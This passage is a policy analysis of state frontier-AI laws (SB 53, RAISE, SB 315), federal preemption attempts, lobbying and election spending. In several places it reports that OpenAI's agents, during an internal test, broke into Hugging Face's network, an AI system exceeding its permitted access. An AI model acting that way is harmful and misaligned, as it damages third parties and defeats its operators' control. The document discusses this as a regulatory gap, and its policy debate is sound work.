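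After *Ross*, developers could still argue that a state law's burdens are excessive, but the argument is weak. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices in *Ross* agreed that the pork producers had not shown this, though for different reasons. Three of the five doubted that judges could compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objections to cruelty at all. But six justices in total wanted to keep the *Pike* test in some form.

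Applied to the frontier laws, *Ross* gives the states a good defense:

- None of the three laws favors local developers. California's falls most heavily on California's own companies.
- A company that sells its models in a state has an obvious connection to that state.
- Publishing a framework and reporting incidents cost a large developer little, so the burden is hard to call excessive.

The rules on internal use are more vulnerable to a legal challenge. New York will require a summary of the risks from models that a company may be using only in San Francisco. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulates transactions elsewhere with no connection to the state, and a developer could argue that New York's rule does exactly that. New York would have a good answer, because OpenAI's internal test in California ended in an attack on Hugging Face, which has its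 headquarters in New York.

A stricter state law would be at greater risk of being struck down. Under SB 1047, California could have asked a court for an order against a dangerous model, and the developer might have had to withdraw the model everywhere to comply. A judge applying *Pike* would have had to count the losses to users in the other 49 states. But preventing mass casualties in California is a much larger benefit than courts usually weigh in these cases.

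### Expertise and secrets

The institutional argument for federal rules is the hardest one for states to answer. Bullock thinks AI could create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, he expects that the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it is responsible for national security and has far more money and technical staff than any state. He wants it to start building the necessary skill now, because an agency cannot acquire that skill in a few months.

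Classified information widens the gap. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct and useful, and much of that knowledge is secret. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senator Cantwell calls for the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, partly for this reason. A state emergency office could not repeat those tests.

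States are adding staff to oversee AI. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported in November that the new unit would enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help write policy. The federal lead in resources is also smaller than it sounds when the comparison is with CAISI, which tests frontier models. CAISI had a budget of about $15 million when the Great American AI Act draft proposed $100 million, while California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for an early version of SB 53. Federal agencies do have an advantage in writing detailed technical rules, which the Commerce Department has done for decades.

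How much expertise a state needs depends on what its law requires. An official can check whether a company has published a framework and kept its promises without scientific expertise, but judging whether the company's safeguards are adequate takes much more. The institutional argument is therefore a good reason for Congress to take charge of verification and emergency powers, but it offers little support for abolishing disclosure duties that states can already enforce, particularly before any federal duty exists.

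### Six attempts to displace state law

Congress can settle most of these arguments by passing a federal law. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried or proposed several ways to block state AI laws.

| Attempt | Effect on states | Duration | Federal duties in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most laws regulating AI | 10 years | None | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
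| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to federal funding | No end date | None at first | Overrides no state law by itself |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | No regulation of AI development | No end date proposed | No new federal regulator | Requires an act of Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws "specifically regulating" AI development | 3 years | Publication, incident reports, outside verification | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
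| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaces laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | No enforcement of state laws on certain major risks | Not settled | Duty of care and a power to block models | Talks stalled |

The first and by far the broadest attempt to preempt state rules was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House put into a large budget bill that it passed by a single vote. Senate Republicans then tried to tie the moratorium to broadband money, and Ted Cruz negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement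 of AI laws*), but it did not pass that year either.

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order sought to put pressure on states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them, including on the ground that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome. States with listed laws could lose money left over from a $42 billion broadband program. The order told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

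Both kinds of pressure have legal weaknesses. After *Ross*, the commerce argument is hard to win against a law that treats all developers alike. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could argue that the president had no authority to add a condition Congress never approved. The funding threat can still work without a court victory if a legislature decides a new AI law is not worth risking its broadband money.

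In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, which the order could not do. It described AI development as an inherently interstate matter with consequences for national security. States would have kept their general laws against fraud and their power to protect children. The White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and proposed no equivalent of SB 53's publication duties, so on frontier safety its recommendations came close to reviving the moratorium.

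The best-known lawsuits over state AI laws, such as xAI's challenge to California's law on training data, concern subjects other than catastrophic risk. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supports the company's challenge to a Minnesota law against tools that make fake nude images. In August, a federal judge was considering whether to block that law. Neither case would decide whether California may require a safety framework, although a ruling for xAI on compelled speech could help a developer challenge such a requirement.

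The administration, too, has often focused on other issues. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a proposal that singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

### Who objects to preemption

State officials of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it. They mainly objected that Congress would stop states from protecting their residents without protecting those residents itself.

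Some conservatives also object on principle to Washington overriding the states. Blackburn worried about children online and about musicians, whose voices Tennessee had protected against AI imitation in 2024. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said in December 2025 that an executive order could not preempt state legislation. Federal preemption could override AI laws in Republican states, including Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, known as TRAIGA.

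The Great American AI Act draft offered something in return for preemption, but it met much the same opposition from the left. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

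Trahan defended the clause in an interview with Hendrix. She said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is just a moratorium, and that she would not sign one. Her draft set a federal standard for developing models and left states in charge of how people deploy and use them. It also preserved privacy, civil rights and consumer protection law, and the common law under which people sue over injuries. The three-year limit would force Congress to review whether the law was working. She contrasted this with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, which has no expiry date.

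Given these protections, Tech Times' headline that the bill would freeze "state consumer protections" was too sweeping. A state could still have sued a developer for deceiving its customers. But two words in the preemption clause gave the critics a reason to distrust the line between development and use.

### "Specifically regulating"

The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Trahan told Hendrix that the area reserved for federal regulation was "frontier model development", but the clause covered every AI model, however small. It defined development to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before deployment whether the model was safe enough.

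No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock worked out its likely meaning by comparing it with others:

| Wording | What a court asks | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" a subject | Does the state law refer to the subject or have a connection with it? | Very broad |
| "Specifically regulating" | Probably, does the law in practice regulate the subject? | Between the two |
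| "Expressly regulates", as in the federal law on spam email | Does the text of the law name the subject and regulate it? | Narrow |

Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect because they have done so with comparable federal statutes. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), another case about California pork. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate, but California banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from animals that could not walk. (Bullock says the ban covered meat from inhumanely raised pigs, but the case concerned the animals' condition at the slaughterhouse.) The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it treated the ban as a rule for how slaughterhouses operate.

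The two pork cases show how much a preemption clause can limit states. In *Ross*, Congress had passed no law on the subject, and California could set conditions on pork sold there even though farmers in Iowa had to rebuild their pens. In *Harris*, Congress had reserved the subject for itself, and California could not get around that by calling its rule a sales ban.

A state AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law appears to regulate a product in use, but if a developer can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law really regulates development. Bullock counts Idaho's law on conversational AI among these uncertain cases.

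He thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced several laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. He lists parts of Texas's TRAIGA, which forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on training data, Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Those privacy rules cover hiring and firing, so the unions had good reason to be concerned.

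Bullock was even more worried about laws that states had not yet written. He expected AI's risks to grow and become harder to deny, which would let states pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A freeze could therefore leave the country with rules designed for older models. He judged the draft harmful on balance, even though he thought its federal duties were the best proposed so far.

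### Displacing only what Congress replaces

Bullock proposed one-to-one preemption instead, in which Congress would displace state duties on catastrophic risk only where it created federal duties of the same kind. A federal incident rule, for example, would replace state incident rules but not a state's chatbot law. He predicted that most AI safety advocates, and other opponents such as child safety groups, would then support the bill or stay neutral. Developers would get the single set of frontier rules they say they want.

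The FRONTIER Act moves toward this bargain, since its sponsors aimed it at the three state frontier laws, but the exchange is still uneven in places. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue, a model above 10^26 operations, and $800 million in AI spending over three years is a large developer in California, with the full set of duties. It would fall short of the $1 billion in spending that makes a developer "large" under the federal bill, so it could escape duties it owes today.

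The lack of an expiry date is a bigger problem. Trahan called the sunset in the June draft a way to force Congress to revisit the issue, but the bill she introduced seven weeks later has none. If agents from another company attacked someone next year and exposed a new gap in the incident rule, only Congress or a federal agency could close it, not California. If the technology changes quickly, a broad clause that lasts three years may do less damage than a narrow one that lasts indefinitely.

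Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further. Federal rules on the privacy of medical records work this way: they override weaker state rules and leave stricter ones in place. Developers would object that this brings back the patchwork of state rules, and they would be right if states used the freedom heavily. As a compromise, Congress could displace each state duty only once the matching federal duty was in force, and restore the state's power if the federal law was not renewed after a few years. Companies would have a single rule while the federal duty was in force, and state protections would remain in effect while the Commerce Department was still drafting their replacements.

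The Senate talks began from a similar idea. According to Rozen, part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. That is narrower than a ban on regulating development, although the senators had not finished the list of risks. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the preemption clause in its draft bill, which shows that developers have not settled on a boundary either.

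By late September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days before the current Congress ends.

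## How objections and objectors changed between proposals

Calls for federal rules came before any of the state frontier laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 mainly because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Other objectors changed their positions less, and some trade groups opposed each new bill even as the duties got lighter.

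### The objections side by side

Each cell lists the main objectors and what happened to the clause they opposed. "Kept" means the clause stayed, and a dash means no source was found. Reactions to the FRONTIER Act mostly concern the June 2026 draft it came from.

| Objection | SB 1047 | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is speculative, or the law should punish misuse | NetChoice, California Chamber; kept | — | Chamber of Progress; kept | CCIA; safeguards duty dropped | — | — |
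| Developers answer for what others do with a model | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz; partly changed | — | CCIA; kept | CCIA; dropped | — | — |
| Duties are vague | Andreessen Horowitz; reworded | Meta; kept | Chamber of Progress; definitions narrowed | CCIA; duty dropped | NetChoice; disputed terms not in final law | — |
| Audits are premature or intrusive | Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic; kept | Industry; kept, with exceptions | Opponents of the bill; dropped | Industry; dropped | NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet; kept, with clearer rules | NetChoice, on the draft; narrowed |
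| Costs will hurt startups or innovation | Y Combinator, NVCA; $10 million fine-tuning minimum added | Meta, Google; kept | Opponents of the bill; revenue threshold raised | CCIA; duties cut | NetChoice; kept | White House, on the draft; duties mostly kept |
| Penalties are too high | NVCA, Andreessen Horowitz; limited to harm or imminent threat | — | Business groups; cut from $10 million to $1 million | CCIA; cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation | NetChoice; kept | — |
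| Wrong level of government | OpenAI, California Chamber; kept | Not applicable | OpenAI; state may accept federal incident rules | OpenAI; matched to California's law | Trump administration; signed anyway | Unions and consumer groups opposed preemption in the draft; narrowed |
| Too weak | Newsom, on small models; vetoed | — | ARI, Stanford; kept | NYU Stern Center, on the lost audits; kept | Some advocates; kept | A safety group, on the draft; emergency powers added |

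Legislators may change a clause for their own reasons, so the table is better evidence of when a clause changed than of why. The reason is clearest for SB 53, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

### Which objections ended and which came back

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, customer checks and perjury clause, so the objections to them ended. In Illinois, a similar change in objections took less than two weeks. On May 26, 2026, Amy Bos of NetChoice told legislators that SB 315's terms were too vague to follow, partly because of two rules that are not in the final law. *Veto Request* (Bos, 2026), her June 2 letter to Governor Pritzker, leaves out that complaint and concentrates on audits.

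Other objections became smaller but did not disappear. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that rivals could obtain developers' secrets from SB 1047's audit reports through a public-records request. SB 53 exempted its confidential reports from such requests and let developers redact what they published. CCIA then objected that developers had to justify their redactions. This objection is much smaller but still real, since describing a secret to justify redacting it can reveal something about it.

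Illinois legislators also improved their audit clause, but objections to it continued. One senator had said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. According to CNHI, a newspaper chain, amendments then clarified who could do the audits, what the audits should cover and how auditors should protect company secrets. TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

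SB 53 is a rough test of whether concessions win over opponents. In July 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless amended. In September, after all thirteen changes, the committee listed the same positions. It warned that some groups might not have had time to update them, but CCIA was still criticizing the law a month later. The concessions may nevertheless have mattered to Newsom, who had to decide whether to sign the bill.

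The California Chamber's opposition had softened since 2024. Its *Floor Alert* (2024) said "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix SB 1047. The Chamber opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", which accepted that some version of a frontier law might be tolerable.

Objectors kept calling for a federal standard whatever the state bills said, and no state can fully satisfy someone who objects to state regulation itself. Lawyers describing the same Illinois law disagreed about whether it made the patchwork of state laws worse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it reinforces a common state model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it adds to an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because Illinois copied most of the earlier laws and added audits.

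Complaints that a rule is too weak have often grown as its duties shrank. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel", and ARI found SB 53 inadequate as a model for federal law. But people also judge a law against the danger they see and the law it would replace. The Great American AI Act draft required more of developers than SB 53 did, yet critics feared what would happen to state laws if it passed. OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, though the law had not changed.

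### Letters that named a clause and proposed a repair

A legislator can act on an objection more easily if it identifies a provision and suggests how to change it. The main letters and statements differ greatly on both points.

| Document | Names a provision? | Proposes a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047, July 23, 2024 | Yes, by section | Yes, in detail |
| Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047, August 2, 2024 | Yes, by section | Asks the author to reconsider the perjury clause; no new wording |
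| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face on SB 1047, August 8, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, August 21, 2024 | Only as examples of federal matters | No |
| OpenAI on California's plans, August 11, 2025 | No | Yes, accept other safety regimes as compliance |
| NetChoice on SB 315, June 2, 2026 | Yes, Section 10(d) | Yes, strike it |
| OpenAI on SB 53, August 2026 | Yes, which models and incidents it covers | Yes |

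Senator Scott Wiener's office replied to OpenAI's 2024 letter the same day. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is almost right, since OpenAI (2024) mentioned the bill's safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement powers and a new Board of Frontier Models only to argue that such matters belonged to the federal government. It didn't say that a protocol should contain something different or that a deadline was too short. Wiener could have met this objection only by withdrawing the bill or leaving the subject to Congress.

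OpenAI's argument could still be right. A person can reasonably think that a state should not regulate something at all, and would then have no reason to suggest better wording. The check only shows whether an amendment could satisfy an objector.

Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter cited many sections of the bill but got an important one wrong. The firm warned that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, not to the original training. The firm's objection to the perjury clause was better. Wiener had said that perjury required an intentional lie, and the firm replied that executives would still have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk. Legislators removed the clause later that month.

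Writing on behalf of open-source developers, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked legislators to define "reasonable assurance" more clearly, to make the new state agency update its thresholds regularly, and to broaden the bill's definition of an open-source model. The August amendments addressed two of these complaints differently, by replacing "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care and abolishing the agency.

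The most influential of these documents was probably the first. Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators narrowed it to what the company called its "safety core". The comparison with what California enacted a year later is striking:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a redacted safety plan and choose its contents | Yes |
| Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty and compliance with the plan | Yes |
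| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules exclude contractors | Yes |
| No customer checks for computing providers | Yes |
| A poor safety plan counts against a developer that contributes to a catastrophe | No |

Anthropic was not the only influence on SB 53, which also followed the report by Newsom's expert group. But the bill's omission of liability after a catastrophe matters, because Anthropic had called such liability "the core of the proposal". In a second letter that August, the company warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices". Critics of SB 53 later made much the same complaint.

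OpenAI's 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 adopted a small part of this idea by letting the state accept certain federal rules for incident reporting. Accepting a signature alone would have gone much too far, since a federal testing agreement might not cover publishing a framework or protecting whistleblowers.

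### Five companies from 2024 to 2026

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (letter, August 21) | Signed the EU Code; lobbied against SB 53 | Endorsed SB 315; asked California to strengthen SB 53 (August) |
| Anthropic | Offered to support an amended SB 1047 (July 23); said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" (August 21) | Supported SB 53; signed the EU Code | Endorsed SB 315; called for binding rules (June); circulated a draft federal bill (October) |
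| Meta | Criticized SB 1047 (letter, June) | Refused to sign the EU Code (July 18); lobbied against SB 53 | Signed the White House accord (September 29) |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 unless amended | Signed the EU Code with a warning about innovation; lobbied against SB 53 | Signed the White House accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 (letter, August 2) | Helped launch a political fund, Leading the Future (August) | Helped finance a campaign against a sponsor of the RAISE Act |

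OpenAI changed the most. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that it had earlier supported an Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability for some catastrophes. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support was an oversight and that it had never backed the liability shield. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315. After the Hugging Face attack, it became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. It still prefers a federal standard, but it now treats state laws as something to improve in the meantime.

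Anthropic (2024) wrote that it was "not certain" the benefits of SB 1047 outweighed its drawbacks. That is less enthusiastic than the account in Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, which says the company "ultimately came out in support". Anthropic worried that audits could lose their focus on safety if the state implemented them badly, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Two years later, it endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois, where legislators had adopted some amendments at its request, according to CNHI.

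Meta and Google have been more consistent in opposing binding state rules. In a June 2024 letter, Meta accused California of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google said SB 1047 would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Both companies have since signed the White House accord, knowing that no court could enforce it. The accord commits them to outside audits before Illinois's requirement starts in 2028.

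### Political spending and the Bores campaign

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. The network supports a light national framework for AI. An opposing group, Public First Action, backs candidates who favor AI safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

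Their most expensive contest was the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while groups favoring AI safety, including Public First Action, spent $19 million for him. The headline overstates how directly the two companies were involved, since Brockman's political donations are not OpenAI's and Anthropic was not the only source of money for Bores.

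Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39% (City & State, 2026). His defeat was a strange victory for opponents of the RAISE Act, because Lasher had also co-sponsored it (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). On election night, Lasher told both companies that he would not take his cues from either.

Nobody can say how many votes the advertising changed. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports frontier regulation, so he has reason to favor this explanation, and it leaves out the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf. Lasher also had Nadler's backing and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

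By late June, AI-related groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections: $22 million by groups favoring lighter rules and nearly $28 million by groups favoring safety regulation. The Bores race therefore accounted for about half of that spending. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Leading the Future still had $50 million in cash on hand as of its last federal filing.

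The spending may be aimed at politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning legislators not to regulate AI without the industry's input, while Public First Action was promising to support those who did regulate it. A legislator might heed the warning even if the advertisements had little effect on voters, who ranked AI 29th among 39 issues in one survey. So far the evidence of intimidation is weak. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he said he would keep working on AI.

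### The charge of burdening rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Others raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI after it asked California for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, said OpenAI could absorb costs that its competitors might not (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

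A law protects leading companies in this way only if they can bear its costs more easily than their rivals can. SB 53 is poorly suited to that because its heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, its compliance costs are small, and the rivals it covers include Google and Meta, which are richer than Anthropic.

The suspicion is more plausible for OpenAI's 2026 request. The company said that its new safeguards for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and considerable computing power. A developer with $600 million in revenue would find a similar requirement much harder to meet than OpenAI would. California could reduce the problem by scaling the requirement to the size of a developer's experiments. The state would still have good reason to impose the requirement, because a smaller company's agents can also break into someone else's network.

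The history of SB 1047 also counts against the theory that large developers wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found in 2024 that no big technology company publicly supported the bill and many opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had to comply, and all three tried to stop or change it.

Companies can also capture regulation by helping to write laws that require little of them. This kind of capture is easier to document, and it should worry supporters of regulation more than opponents. House Science Committee Democrats warned in 2024 that if only a few firms had to comply with SB 1047, those firms could "influence regulatory processes to protect their power". SB 53 became much lighter after industry lobbying, and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would have required the federal government to prove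 its case in court before blocking a model.

### The charge of protecting investments

Supporters of SB 1047, for their part, accused its critics of protecting their own money. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that it had investments in nearly 100 AI development firms. Transformer noted that both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI while presenting themselves as defenders of "the little guy". Astral Codex Ten complained that the politicians who cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, did not mention that she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

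These interests are real, but they don't predict a position very well. Andreessen Horowitz had stakes in both OpenAI and many startups, so almost any position it took on SB 1047 would have helped some of its investments. If the bill had protected OpenAI from competition, the firm would have gained on its OpenAI stake and lost on many of its startups. It would have lost on OpenAI and gained on many of the startups if the bill had slowed OpenAI without affecting them.

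### Why a motive does not settle an argument

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who makes it or what they hope to gain. Andreessen Horowitz stood to benefit from removing SB 1047's perjury clause, but anyone could read the clause and see that it applied to uncertain predictions. Anthropic may benefit from rules it already follows, but that doesn't make it wrong to say that a company should be honest about its safety tests.

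Motive matters more when outsiders can't verify a claim themselves. Only a developer knows exactly what its compliance will cost, how close its models came to a dangerous threshold, or whether it would leave California. A company with a financial interest in the answer has a reason to exaggerate, so a legislator should ask for figures or internal records before relying on such a claim. The same applies to a company that says a new duty would be easy to meet.

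A change of position should also be judged separately from its motive. When OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, it may have wanted to repair its reputation, burden its competitors or prevent another attack, and quite possibly all three. California doesn't need to know which to decide whether to accept the proposal, because the gap in its incident rule exists regardless of why OpenAI pointed it out.
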